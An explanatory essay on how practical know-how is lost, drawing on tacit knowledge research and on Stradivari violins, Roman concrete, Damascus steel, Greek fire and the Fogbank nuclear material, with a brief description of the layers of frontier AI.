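# How technological know-how gets lost, and whether frontier AI could be

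## What it means to lose know-how

Know-how is the practical ability to make or do something to a required standard. It differs from knowing that the thing is possible. Most physics students know roughly why lasers work, but few could build one. A society keeps its know-how in documents, in tools and finished objects, and in practitioners, the people who can carry out the technique now. Because practitioners often die, retire or change trades long before the documents decay, a technique can be lost while its drawings survive.

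The violins of Cremona, in northern Italy, are a familiar case. The city's museum holds Antonio Stradivari's notes and moulds. Yet the nineteenth-century violin makers who tried to copy Cremonese instruments, about a hundred years after the best of them were made, had to rediscover the skill for themselves, according to *Value Creation and Knowledge Loss* (Cattani, Dunbar and Shapira, 2012). People disagree about whether anything is still missing. Many performers believe that no living maker can equal a Stradivari, while the makers claim that they can, and that they know more about violins than anyone before them. The case raises the questions of why notes and moulds might not be enough to preserve a skill, and how to tell whether a skill has been lost or is only believed to be.

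### Explicit and tacit knowledge

The usual explanation for the first starts with Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher who brought the idea of tacit knowledge into the study of science in the mid-twentieth century. His starting point was that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among thousands or keep a bicycle upright without being able to explain how they do it.

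A harder example of Polanyi's concerns surgeons. A student who has memorised a thousand thin cross-sections of the human body, which together fix the position of every organ, may still not grasp which organs lie behind which. One can object that the slices, given their order and spacing, contain the full arrangement, so all of it can be put into words. Polanyi answered that somebody still has to interpret the slices, and that the skill of interpreting a record is never contained in the record.

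*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) uses a plainer definition that is enough for practical purposes, borrowed from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store and copy without its author. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Scholars disagree about whether it can be. The management theorist Ikujiro Nonaka held that tacit knowledge could be converted into explicit knowledge, a view that *Rethinking Tacit Knowledge* criticises as a misrepresentation of Polanyi. This disagreement matters less for the question of loss. If the only person who knows a trick dies without writing it down, their successors are in the same position whether the trick was inexpressible or merely unwritten.

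Much process knowledge, which is knowledge of how to run a production process reliably, could be written down but hasn't been. Carrigan's example is Iran's early work on centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The engineers had the materials and plenty of information, but a significant number of their machines still went out of balance and destroyed themselves. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said this happened because technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands. Traces of sweat and skin were enough to unbalance a machine turning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. An instruction to wear fabric gloves is easy to write down once somebody knows that it matters.

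### The TEA laser

Polanyi argued mostly from everyday examples. Harry Collins, a British sociologist, provided evidence from working laboratories in *The TEA Set* (1974), which followed one new device, the TEA laser, as it spread. The TEA laser is a carbon dioxide laser that runs at atmospheric pressure, where an electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of exciting the gas evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory prevented this by firing pulses across the laser's axis that were too short for an arc to form, and announced the result in early 1970. The device was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

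In the summer of 1971 Collins set out to find every British laboratory that was building a TEA laser. He asked each laboratory to name others, which gave him seven. He then sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked grant applications and searched for papers citing the original articles, but found no more. He interviewed members of all seven, and later of the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain, and reconstructed who had learned what from whom. Success was easy to judge because a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

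Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, and the sources included preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from a laboratory with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or a transfer of staff. Collins mapped twelve such links, and in four of them someone had worked for a time at the laboratory that already had the laser. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built the laser.

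Decades later, in the Physics Today interview, Collins gave the simplest account of why the copies failed. A circuit diagram shows that a lead joins the capacitor to the top electrode, but not that the lead has to be short. People who worked from the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the long lead then had too much inductance (opposition to a sudden change in current) for the laser to work. Visitors to a successful laboratory had seen the capacitor held close to the electrode on a metal frame, so they built a frame too. Experts also overstated some requirements. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. Another laboratory spent perhaps six months and £2,000 on the job and found it impossible, while an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail and had no trouble.

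The study has limits, most of which Collins pointed out himself. Some of the gap was due to secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that researchers publish enough to prove that something worked but never enough for a rival to repeat it. A much fuller article appeared later, with scale drawings and part numbers. When Collins wrote, an American laboratory was trying to follow it and had begun by telephoning the authors. He had also picked a new experimental field partly because tacit knowledge would be easy to see there, and he accepted that somebody might reinvent the laser without reading anything. In 2021 he put the finding more strongly, saying that people needed to have spent time in a successful laboratory. The 1974 version, in which telephone calls also count, is the better guide.

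The study is also about the transfer of know-how rather than its loss, since every British group could call somebody who had built a working laser. It does show that, for the people Collins interviewed, the papers of 1970 and 1971 would not have been enough to build one without that help.

Collins's second case is closer to loss, because for about twenty years only one group had the skill. Physicists at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals, once set vibrating, rang for an extraordinarily long time. They measured a quality factor, the standard measure of how long such ringing lasts, of up to 400 million. Laboratories in the United States, Australia and Scotland could not get above about 50 million, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian figure. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a Glasgow team visited Moscow for a week in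 1998 and hosted a Russian colleague for another week, but still could not reproduce the high values. The Russian returned in the summer of 1999, and after one more week they measured a value above 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

From this work Collins sorted what a visit can pass on into five kinds:

- things the expert conceals, or has no room to print;
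- things the expert does not think to mention and the learner does not think to ask;
- things that one has to see or feel;
- things the expert does without realising that they matter;
- abilities, such as speaking grammatically, that nobody knows how to explain.

Visits can become less necessary as a field matures. Once scientists understand why a habit they hadn't noticed matters, they can write it down, and someone may eventually build a machine that needs no special skill. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), gives the example of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. Each laboratory at first depended on one technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy the equipment. How much of a technique is tacit therefore changes over time, and newer techniques are easier to lose.

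### What happens when the teaching stops

Polanyi wrote in 1958 that because such skills pass only from master to apprentice, an art that falls out of use for a generation "is altogether lost" (quoted in *A Toolkit for Travelling Facts*).

Miton and DeDeo (2022), in *The Cultural Transmission of Tacit Knowledge*, built a mathematical model that gives some support to this, and that also explains how apprenticeship can work at all when the master cannot say what he is doing. They treat a practice as a list of details, each of which a person does in one of two ways, +1 or −1. A rider holds her hands high or low, her back straight or relaxed. Some settings go well together and others clash, and the learner can feel the difference. The probability that a learner ends up with a given pattern of settings s depends on two scores, F for how well the settings fit together and G for how closely they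 follow the teacher:

$$P(s) \propto e^{\beta F(s) + \tau G(s)}, \qquad F(s) = \sum_{i,j} r_{ij} s_i s_j, \qquad G(s) = \sum_{k \in T} t_k s_k$$

Here s_i is the learner's setting for detail i. The number r_ij is positive if details i and j work best in the same setting and negative if they work best in opposite ones, and β is the learner's sensitivity to that feedback. T is the small set of details the teacher corrects, t_k is the setting she insists on for detail k, and τ is how firmly she insists.

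In simulations of a practice with thirty details, learners copied it perfectly about 70% of the time when a teacher corrected only four of them, because correct settings support one another. Wrong settings do too, so the learners who failed often failed badly. When groups of learners voted on which version to teach next, a practice could stay the same for hundreds of generations and then suddenly change to a different one. After that, the old practice was "essentially impossible to recover", except by accident.

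The simulation uses no field data, and its teacher is idealized because the program searches for the four most useful details to correct, which no real master can do. "Recover" here also means returning to the same pattern, but the thirty-detail model has roughly a dozen stable patterns, and some of the others may work about as well. A workshop that has lost its old method may still find another way to do the job. Dennis, who studies nuclear weapons programmes, reaches a milder conclusion than Polanyi's: a lack of tacit knowledge probably means more early failures, higher costs and a longer wait, but is unlikely to stop a project outright.

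### Loss and its look-alikes

Know-how is genuinely lost, then, for as long as nobody in a stated group can reach the old standard by any method, and the surviving records and objects are not enough to let them do so without new research. Three other things are also often called loss.

Abandonment is stopping by choice, and the ability may or may not survive it. A team that stops in spring can probably resume in autumn, but may be unable to thirty years later. The golden hands of PCR are an example of replacement. The manual skill may well have faded, but laboratories still get the result, so the ability that people cared about is intact. An organisation can also let a skill lapse while others keep it. That may be expensive for the organisation, but it can recover the skill by hiring somebody or arranging a visit. Researchers in Glasgow could learn the sapphire measurement in a few weeks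 of visits because a group in Moscow could still do it. If the Moscow group had broken up in 1997, the Glasgow researchers would have had only the published figure, which they would have had reason to suspect was wrong.

Four questions separate these cases.

1. Was the technique really practised to the standard claimed? If not, there was nothing to lose.
2. Did the ability end everywhere, or only in one place?
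3. Did anyone try to repeat it and fail, or has nobody tried? Without an attempt, "nobody can do this" may only mean that nobody wants to.
4. How much new research did recovery take? A week with the old notebook points to abandonment. Years of experiment mean that the notebook was missing something.

In an invented example, a family glassworks made red goblets, coloured with copper, and closed in 1950 when the last son died. The recipe book, the moulds and about forty goblets survive. Local people say that the glass was a unique red and could not break. A museum tests a chipped goblet and finds that it breaks like any other glass, which disproves half of the claim. The red is real, and equally even in all forty goblets.

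Then a historian finds that the foreman had moved to a works across the border and made the same red there until 1985, so until then the skill had lapsed in only one firm. From 1985 to 2010 nobody tries to make the glass, because cheaper reds are on sale, so we can't tell from those years whether anyone still could. In 2010 the museum commissions replicas, and two experienced glassmakers follow the recipe book exactly and get green. After fourteen months of trials and chemical analysis, they learn two things the family never knew and so never wrote down: copper turns glass red only when oxygen is short, and the old furnace had a bad flue that starved the fire of air.

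The know-how for making the colour was lost, certainly from 2010 and possibly from 1985, and relearning it took fourteen months. The unbreakable glass is a legend. If the first batch in 2010 had come out red, the know-how would count as abandoned rather than lost, even though the works had closed and the family had died.

### The layers of frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the means of making them. It depends on ideas, code, data, weights, chips and skilled people, six layers that could each survive or fail separately. A model is in essence a very large formula, and its weights are billions of numbers in that formula, set by training. Engineers start with random weights and feed in data, mostly text, in batches. For each batch, the code has the model predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts each weight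 slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months. More training follows, on worked examples, people's ratings of answers, and problems with checkable solutions. The ideas are the methods used, such as the formula's design and the training recipe. The skilled people choose the data and settings and find out what is wrong when a run fails. The finished weights are stored in files that anyone with access can copy exactly. Someone with a copy, and the code and chips to run it, can use the model without being able to train another, so the four questions can have different answers for different layers.

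## Pre-modern techniques and how to tell real losses from legends

Stradivari violins, Roman concrete, Damascus steel and Greek fire are popular examples of lost technology. Judged by the four questions, the loss of Stradivari's technique is mostly a legend, and the claim that Roman concrete was lost rests mostly on a misunderstanding about what was missing. Damascus steel and Greek fire were probably real losses, though the causes are less certain than the usual stories suggest.

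### Stradivari's violins

Most of the evidence for the performers' side of the Stradivari dispute is flawed because the players and listeners knew which instrument they were judging and roughly what it had cost. Claudia Fritz, an acoustics researcher in Paris, and her colleagues hid this information from participants in three experiments published between 2012 and 2017.

The first test took place in a hotel room in Indianapolis during a violin competition. Twenty-one experienced players compared three new violins with two Stradivaris and one violin by Guarneri del Gesù, Stradivari's neighbour in Cremona. The players wore welding goggles in dim light, and scent on each chin rest hid the smell of old wood. When asked which violin they would most like to take home, thirteen chose a new one and eight chose an old one, and the least popular of the six was a Stradivari.

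Critics objected that a hotel room is a poor place to judge a concert instrument, so the second experiment held one of its two 75-minute sessions in a concert hall. Ten well-known soloists tried six new violins and six old Italian ones, five of them by Stradivari. Six of the ten chose a new violin to replace their own on an imaginary tour. When they guessed whether an instrument was old or new, they were right 31 times and wrong 33 times. The third experiment tested whether old violins carry better to the back of a hall, using audiences of 55 near Paris and 82 in New York. On average, the listeners thought that three new violins projected better than three Stradivaris, and they could not tell which were which.

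The samples were small, and the researchers chose the new violins from a larger pool, so the result applies only to good modern makers. In Indianapolis, the owners of the old violins also refused to let anyone adjust them. All three trials could have missed a slight advantage in the best Stradivaris. But ten soloists couldn't pick out the old violins, which is strong evidence against the claim that they are obviously and unreachably better.

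Nineteenth-century copyists had to work out the skill again, which shows that the methods of Stradivari's workshop did lapse. But on this evidence today's makers reach the old standard, whether or not they use his methods.

### Roman concrete

Roman builders bound lumps of rock together with a mortar of lime and volcanic ash. Their vaults and harbours have lasted so long that even specialists call this concrete a lost technology, as Elsen, Cizer and Snellings did in the title of *Lessons from a lost technology* (2013).

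The basic recipe survived because Vitruvius, a Roman architect of the first century BC, wrote it down in *The Ten Books on Architecture*. He told builders to burn white stone to make lime, choosing hard, close-grained stone for structural work, and then to slake the lime by adding water. They should mix one part lime with three parts pit sand, or with two parts river or sea sand, which crushed brick would improve. Modern readers can still use such instructions. *Research team recreates ancient underwater concrete technology* (2005) reports that Robert Hohlfelder, a historian and underwater archaeologist at the University of Colorado, and his colleagues drew on an ancient architect's text to build a concrete pier under water in 2005.

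Practice also continued in some places. Byzantine, Seljuk and Ottoman builders used a water-resistant lime mortar made with crushed brick, as *Improving Lime-Based Restoration Mortars* describes. *Sustainable Mortars for Application in the Cultural Heritage Field* reports that brick made a poorer mortar than natural volcanic ash did, which weakens this as evidence of continuity. But the ash was still known in the 1750s. When the English engineer John Smeaton was rebuilding the Eddystone lighthouse, he tested limes from several places with and without pozzolana, the Romans' volcanic ash, according to the blog The Roots of Progress.

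The missing knowledge was an explanation of why the concrete lasts, which the Romans did not have either. Vitruvius knew what to do but had the wrong reasons for it. He thought that rocks were made of air, water, earth and fire, and that burning limestone emptied its pores so that it would mix readily with sand. He noticed that the stone lost about a third of its weight in the kiln and thought this was water boiling out, but most of the loss is carbon dioxide.

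However, recent research on durability suggests that his text may leave out a step. Roman concrete is full of white lumps of lime, a few millimetres across or larger, which earlier researchers had put down to poor burning or careless mixing. *Hot mixing* (Seymour, Maragh and colleagues, 2023) examined ten fragments from the city wall of Privernum, near Rome. Many of the lumps had a core rich in calcium and a rim where the lime had reacted with the surrounding mortar. The forms of calcium carbonate inside suggested that the lime had changed in hot, dry conditions. The paper proposed that the builders had used quicklime, which is burnt lime that has not been slaked, and mixed it with the ash before or while adding water. Quicklime reacts violently with water and gives off heat. This would use up or drive off the water around the larger pieces and leave them as lumps.

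The lumps might also explain the concrete's durability. When a crack runs through one, water dissolves some of the calcium and carries it into the crack, where it hardens again. To test this, Seymour and colleagues cast cylinders from modern Portland cement and fly ash with added quicklime, split them, left a gap of about half a millimetre and ran water through. The flow started at 10 to 30 litres an hour and almost stopped within one to three weeks. A cylinder without quicklime was still leaking after thirty days. The test shows that lumps of lime can seal cracks in a modern mix, which makes it plausible that they did so in Roman concrete.

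Better evidence for the method itself came from Pompeii, where the eruption of AD 79 buried a house in the middle of building work. Excavators found unfinished walls, tools for weighing and measuring, and piles of dry material. One pile contained intact fragments of quicklime already mixed with the other ingredients, according to MIT News' *Pompeii offers insights into ancient Roman building technology*. This is more convincing than evidence from a finished wall because it shows the mix before anyone added water. Pompeii is only one site, however, and Live Science's *This has re-written our understanding of Roman concrete manufacture* cautions that it is hard to tell how widespread the method was. Admir Masic, who led both studies, also has a commercial interest in the subject because he started a company that applies lessons from Roman concrete to modern mixes.

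There are several ways to reconcile the evidence from Pompeii with Vitruvius's text. Builders may have changed their methods in the century between Vitruvius and the eruption. In Cyprus Mail's *Scientists discover secrets of ancient Roman concrete at Pompeii* (2025), Masic compared this possible change to the gap between rotary telephones and smartphones. Alternatively, modern readers may have misunderstood Vitruvius. Seymour and colleagues point out that he used the Latin word *macerata* for soaking lime for plaster but *extincta* for preparing structural lime, and they suggest that *extincta* could mean adding water together with all the other ingredients. If they are right, the recipe was complete, but its readers no longer knew what one of its words meant. Some builders may also have used both kinds of lime.

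Not everyone accepts that the lumps are a sign of hot mixing. Zhu, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Mineralized carbonates contribute to the millennial durability of Roman concrete*, studied a never-restored piece of a latrine at Hadrian's Villa, east of Rome. They found similar lumps but no direct evidence of deliberate hot mixing. Incomplete burning and partial slaking, followed by centuries of slow change, would explain what they saw. All the lime had turned into calcite, a form of calcium carbonate, so they couldn't tell whether the builders had added quicklime or slaked lime.

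Their finding that matters more for the question of loss is that calcite, the main binder in the latrine's concrete, formed gradually as the lime absorbed carbon dioxide from the air. Some of the strength that people admire today therefore developed after the builders had left. A modern builder who followed the same steps would have to wait centuries to find out whether the result was as good.

The comparison with modern concrete is also unfair. Most modern structures contain steel bars, which rust, and the reaction that strengthened the latrine slowly removes the steel's protection against rust. Scientific American's *Meet the 1,900-year-old latrine helping explain how Roman concrete grew stronger* quotes Maria Juenger, a concrete specialist at the University of Texas who had no part in the study, calling steel "the elephant in the room". The sample is biased too, because the Roman concrete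 that crumbled is no longer there to compare.

Roman concrete was therefore not a real loss by the four questions. Western Europe largely stopped building in concrete on that scale, but the main instructions and related practices survived. Hot mixing is the best candidate for a missing step, but Seymour and colleagues note that it exists in modern mortar-making, so scholars may have lost only the knowledge that the Romans used it.

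### Damascus steel

European travellers admired Middle Eastern swords whose blades had a pattern like flowing water. Smiths forged these from small cakes of high-carbon steel, known as wootz, which steelmakers in India and elsewhere produced in sealed crucibles. The pattern consists of rows of tiny, hard particles of iron carbide, which show up pale against darker metal when acid etches the surface. Most knives now sold as Damascus steel are instead made by welding together layers of two ordinary steels.

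Smiths seem to have stopped making the best blades around 1750 and the last poor ones in the early nineteenth century. Capable people tried to find out how the blades worked. Michael Faraday analysed wootz around 1820 and wrongly credited its qualities to small amounts of alumina and silica.

The most thorough modern attempt to reproduce Damascus steel was by metallurgist John Verhoeven of Iowa State University, Florida bladesmith Alfred Pendray and William Dauksch, who had worked in the steel industry. *The Key Role of Impurities in Ancient Damascus Steel Blades* (1998) describes how they made ingots in crucibles, forged them into blades and compared the results with museum pieces. They could reproduce the surface pattern and microscopic structure, provided the steel contained traces of certain elements. Vanadium worked best, and a few thousandths of one per cent was enough.

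In their explanation, solid metal grows through a freezing ingot in branching, tree-like crystals. The vanadium tends to stay in the remaining liquid, so it becomes concentrated between the branches. Hammering flattens these regions into thin sheets. Each time the smith heats the blade, some of the carbide particles dissolve, and each time the blade cools, carbide forms again. The particles last and grow best where there is vanadium, so after many rounds of heating and hammering they gather along the sheets. Cutting through the sheets reveals them as bands. Without the trace elements, the same work produces a blade with no clear pattern.

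This suggests how a craft could end even though its practitioners changed nothing. Suppose a smith's supplier starts buying from a district where the ore contains no vanadium. The new ingots look like the old ones. The smith heats and hammers them as his father did, but no pattern appears. He cannot detect vanadium, which chemists did not identify until the nineteenth century. After enough failures he stops trying and has nothing to teach his apprentices, so when good ore comes back on the market, nobody knows how to use it. Workers at an American plant that made Fogbank, a nuclear weapons material, later also unknowingly depended on an impurity.

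Verhoeven and his colleagues offered this as a possible history, and it is the weakest part of their case. Nobody has produced a record of a mine running out or of merchants switching suppliers at the right time. Archaeologists have found remains of crucible steelmaking in Central Asia, Iran, India and Sri Lanka, so the failure of one ore would not obviously have stopped smiths who bought their steel elsewhere. The tiny amount of vanadium required also counts partly against this history, because the less a blade needs, the more ores would have contained enough.

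The loss may also have an economic explanation. Guns reduced the demand for fine swords, and cheap European steel undercut the Indian product. On this account, the skill faded after smiths abandoned the work.

Others had claimed earlier that they had recovered the steel. Pavel Anosov, who ran an ironworks at Zlatoust in the Urals, reported making patterned crucible steel by the 1840s. In the 1980s Jeffrey Wadsworth and Oleg Sherby, metallurgists in California, described a method in which trace elements played no special part, though Verhoeven disputed that their steel had the same structure as the old blades. If Anosov's steel was as good as he said, the gap lasted only a few decades.

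Even so, the know-how for making the pattern looks like a real loss. Skilled investigators could not reproduce it from surviving blades and ingots alone, and recovering it took years of experiments. Those experiments are much stronger evidence for how the pattern forms than for why people stopped making it. They provide no evidence for the stories of swords that could slice a falling silk scarf, which belong in the same category as the unbreakable glass.

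### Greek fire

Greek fire was a burning liquid that the Byzantine (eastern Roman) navy sprayed at enemy ships through metal tubes. The chronicler Theophanes credited it to Kallinikos, a refugee from Syria who reached Constantinople in the 670s, when Arab fleets were threatening the city. Panigrahy (2018), in *Can Knowledge be preserved in the long run?*, calls it a classic example of lost technology and says it disappeared "with the decline of the Greek civilization". His source is a website's list of ten lost technologies, and the date is wrong if he means ancient Greece, because the weapon appeared about a thousand years after classical Athens was at its height.

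There is no serious doubt that Greek fire existed and worked, because both the Byzantines and their victims described it. But the Byzantines took great care not to reveal how it worked. In the tenth century, the emperor Constantine VII advised his son to refuse any foreigner who asked for it, and to reply that an angel had revealed the secret to the first Christian emperor on condition that only Christians in the capital make it.

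The historian Alex Roland argued in 1992 that the Byzantines protected Greek fire by dividing up the knowledge of how it worked. A working system needed the liquid, the apparatus that heated and pumped it, suitable ships and trained crews. If the people responsible for each part knew little about the others, an enemy who captured one person would not learn much. In 812 the Bulgars seized 36 of the tubes used to spray the liquid, along with a supply of it, but no source records that they used them.

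The same precaution makes a secret easier to lose. A coup or a siege may end an art that only a few people in one city know, while an art practised in hundreds of workshops can survive the closure of most of them. Nobody recorded when the last person who understood the whole system died. References to the weapon become scarce in the twelfth century, and it does not appear in accounts of the Fourth Crusade's attack on Constantinople in 1203 and 1204, though the defenders badly needed it.

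Secrecy may not have been the only cause. By then the empire had lost territory that could have supplied raw materials and had let its fleet run down, so even an emperor with the full instructions might have lacked both the ingredients and the ships. But secrecy clearly prevented later generations from recovering the technique, because it left them no written account to work from.

John Haldon, a historian of Byzantium, spent decades studying Greek fire and in the early 2000s helped to build a working projector from materials and metalwork that he thought had been available at the time. It threw a jet of flame about ten to fifteen metres, far enough to set fire to a ship alongside. This makes the medieval descriptions credible, since it shows that craftsmen of the period could have built a device that behaved as described. It doesn't establish that they built it the same way, because the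 sources are too vague to check the details against, and Haldon's team started out knowing that flamethrowers are possible.

The Byzantine method is therefore still unknown and perhaps always will be. Armies eventually found another way to project burning liquid, and had flamethrowers by the First World War. The ability was probably lost for several centuries in between, but the evidence is weaker than for Damascus steel because few people are known to have tried and failed to reproduce the weapon. Other medieval armies had their own incendiaries, so the loss was limited to one especially effective system.

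### Has any technology gone extinct?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in *What Technology Wants* (2010) that technologies, unlike species, hardly ever die out worldwide, and that somebody is still making almost everything people have ever made. Most of these cases are compatible with his claim.

To support his claim, Kelly looked for every item on a page of farm tools from the 1894–95 catalogue of Montgomery Ward, an American mail-order company, and found that he could still buy nearly all of them new. He also cited an estimate that some five thousand American hobbyists chip flint into more than a million arrowheads and spear points a year. Robert Krulwich, a reporter for American public radio, doubted the claim in 2011 and asked listeners for counter-examples, but few of their suggestions held up.

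The catalogue is biased towards techniques that survive. Its goods were recent, simple and popular, many workshops knew how to make them, and drawings and specimens are plentiful. A mail-order catalogue would never have included Greek fire. Kelly's challenge also depends on people being able to name what has disappeared, which they can't do if a technique left neither a name nor an object. Panigrahy points out that people mostly lose knowledge without noticing, because if they noticed they would try to keep it.

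Whether a technology counts as lost also depends on how finely one divides technologies. People stopped making patterned wootz swords but kept making other swords. Kelly asked whether a kind of tool still exists, and a kind of tool can survive after people lose the ability to make its best examples. His claim is also about the whole world, so it is compatible with the severe local losses that researchers have described in Tasmania and among the Polar Inuit of Greenland.

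Flint-knapping shows why a revived technique should not be counted as one that survived. Some peoples went on making stone tools into modern times, so the craft as a whole never stopped. Many particular styles did, and archaeologists and hobbyists recovered them by breaking a great deal of stone. That history makes no difference to someone who wants a spear point today, but it matters to anyone asking whether know-how can be lost. If a technique took years of experiment to recover, counting it as having survived ignores both the time it was unavailable and the work needed to relearn it. Verhoeven, Pendray and Dauksch's work on Damascus steel is likewise evidence of revival rather than survival.

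Kelly's claim about permanent loss is better supported. When people have wanted an old result badly enough and had specimens to compare their work with, they have usually found some way to produce it. The exception he allowed was the khipu, the knotted cords on which the Inca kept records. Hundreds survive in museums, and anyone can tie the knots, but nobody can fully read them.

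## Fogbank and what the records left out

Fogbank is the code name of a material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which the US Navy carries on submarine missiles. Its composition is secret. Nobody knows exactly when or why the last capable makers of Damascus steel and Greek fire stopped, but Fogbank is recent enough that auditors could interview people who tried to make it again. The main public account is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress.

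New Fogbank had to match the original. The United States stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992 and has since refurbished old warheads instead of developing new designs. Without a test explosion, the best reason to trust a refurbished warhead is that its parts match those in warheads that worked in earlier tests. A different material might have worked just as well, but that would have been hard to prove.

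### How production stopped and restarted

The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank in the 1980s. Production ended in the 1990s according to GAO, though The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* puts the facility's closure just after Y-12 finished the last W76 in 1989. The government then dismantled the facility, apart from a small pilot plant that had made test quantities. Nobody was yet planning to refurbish the W76, so the government abandoned a process it had no further use for.

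The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, began the W76 refurbishment in 2000. By then almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left, and there were few records of the process. NNSA recognised this as one of the biggest risks to the programme and made a sensible plan to build a new plant early enough for two years of trial production, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute that was easier to make.

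It soon dropped the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. NNSA's own review of the earlier W87 warhead refurbishment warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. There were better reasons too. Computer simulations were not yet good enough to show that a substitute would behave exactly like Fogbank, and the Navy strongly preferred a material with a record of successful tests.

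The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other warheads. After work resumed in 2004, staff learned that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality, but they did less work than NNSA had planned.

The new plant was due to open in March 2005 but opened about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in thirty years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about which safety rules applied, until NNSA insisted, at a late stage, on the stricter rules for nuclear facilities. The manager of the W76 programme could not settle the dispute because he had no authority over the construction. The delay halved the time available for relearning the process.

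In March 2007 NNSA discovered that the final batches of Fogbank were faulty. It declared a "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for the weapons laboratories and plants. It still could not produce the first refurbished warhead by September 2007 as planned. It also resumed developing a substitute, since the simulations had improved.

NNSA later said it had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008. Arms Control Wonk's *W76 LEP Back on Track* (2008) reported in August that Y-12 had completed the first set of refurbished parts. The first whole warhead followed in September, a year late.

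Some people also blamed Fogbank for later delays, probably wrongly. The Navy still had no refurbished warheads in mid-2009, and the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, insisted that Fogbank was the reason. The arms-control analyst Jeffrey Lewis argued in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP* (2009) that the more likely cause was the system that arms and fires the warhead. NNSA confirmed a fault in that system but denied that it was holding up deliveries.

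### What the delay cost

GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went to solving the production problems and $23 million to developing the substitute. The other $24 million kept Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, on standby during fiscal year 2008. Part of Pantex's task was to keep its technicians in practice while NNSA relearned how to make Fogbank.

Some later accounts give a total of $92 million, which is exactly $69 million plus $23 million, so they probably counted the substitute twice. A Washington Post story also wrongly gave the $23 million as the cost of the new plant, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* (2009) noted.

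None of these figures is the full cost of relearning. Only the $22 million went directly on making the process work again, and because it was an overrun, it excludes whatever NNSA had already budgeted, such as the planned trials in the pilot plant. Most of the cost of the new building wasn't a relearning cost, because NNSA had dismantled the old one and would have needed a replacement even if all the original staff had still been there.

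### The missing impurity

*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009) explains the faulty batches. It appeared in the journal of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which was responsible for the nuclear part of the refurbished W76. According to The War Zone, which quotes and summarises the article, staff reconstructed the process from historical records because most of the people who had worked on the original were "no longer available". When they followed it in the new plant, the Fogbank came out purer than the original and did not work properly, because the warhead design depended on the old level of impurity.

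The cause was a change in one of the ingredients. In the 1980s, cleaning this ingredient left traces of a substance that produced an impurity during processing. The impurity slightly altered the structure of the finished Fogbank, and a later stage of production relied on this altered structure, although nobody had realised it. More thorough modern cleaning removed the substance, so the impurity did not form and the structure came out wrong. Once the team understood this, they worked out how much of the impurity was needed, added a separate step to supply it and monitored the level.

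The original makers could not have recorded that the impurity mattered because they did not know it. It came in with an ordinary ingredient, and they had no reason to think it was useful. Purity standards usually set a maximum for a contaminant, but rarely a minimum. The original team had seen similar production failures, but evidently did not trace them to the impurity level. Even if they had written down everything they knew, someone following their instructions with a cleaner ingredient could still have made bad Fogbank.

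Any visitor could see the short lead in the TEA laser, but a visitor to Y-12 in 1985 would have learned nothing about the impurity without analysing the ingredient and knowing what to look for. The missing information was not part of the workers' skill or judgement. The family in the invented glassworks depended on their bad flue in the same way.

Keeping the original staff might therefore not have prevented the failure in 2007. They would have had the same cleaner ingredient and would not have known what was missing. They might have found the cause sooner, though, because some of them would have remembered the earlier failures and what they had tried.

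Fuller records could have helped too, if they had covered the conditions of production as well as the instructions. If the old plant had kept a sealed jar of each ingredient and a chemical analysis of every good batch, the engineers of 2007 could have compared these with their own materials and seen that something was missing, even though nobody in the 1980s could have told them why it mattered. But a plant cannot measure and store everything, so its staff have to choose what to keep without knowing what will be important later.

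Continuous production gives more protection. If Y-12 had still been making Fogbank when the cleaning method changed, the batches would suddenly have turned bad. Staff could have asked what had changed that month and compared the bad material with good material. By 2007 they were using a new building, new equipment and a reconstructed process, so the cause could have been almost anywhere.

Even makers who never stop production can lose a technique if they have no way to find out why a batch fails, as may have happened to the smiths who made Damascus steel. The Fogbank team had help from a national laboratory, and made good material again about a year after discovering the faulty batches.

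People outside the weapons programme cannot check this explanation, because the process is classified and the article describes the laboratory's own work. But the explanation is specific and fits the auditors' finding that the trouble appeared in the final batches.

### Was Fogbank forgotten?

According to GAO, NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". NNSA rejected this in an August 2009 Q&A, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It said it had neither lost the recipe nor forgotten how to make Fogbank, but had needed to build a new production line from scratch and had met the difficulties to be expected with a complex material. It conceded that the retirement of many experienced staff had made the work harder.

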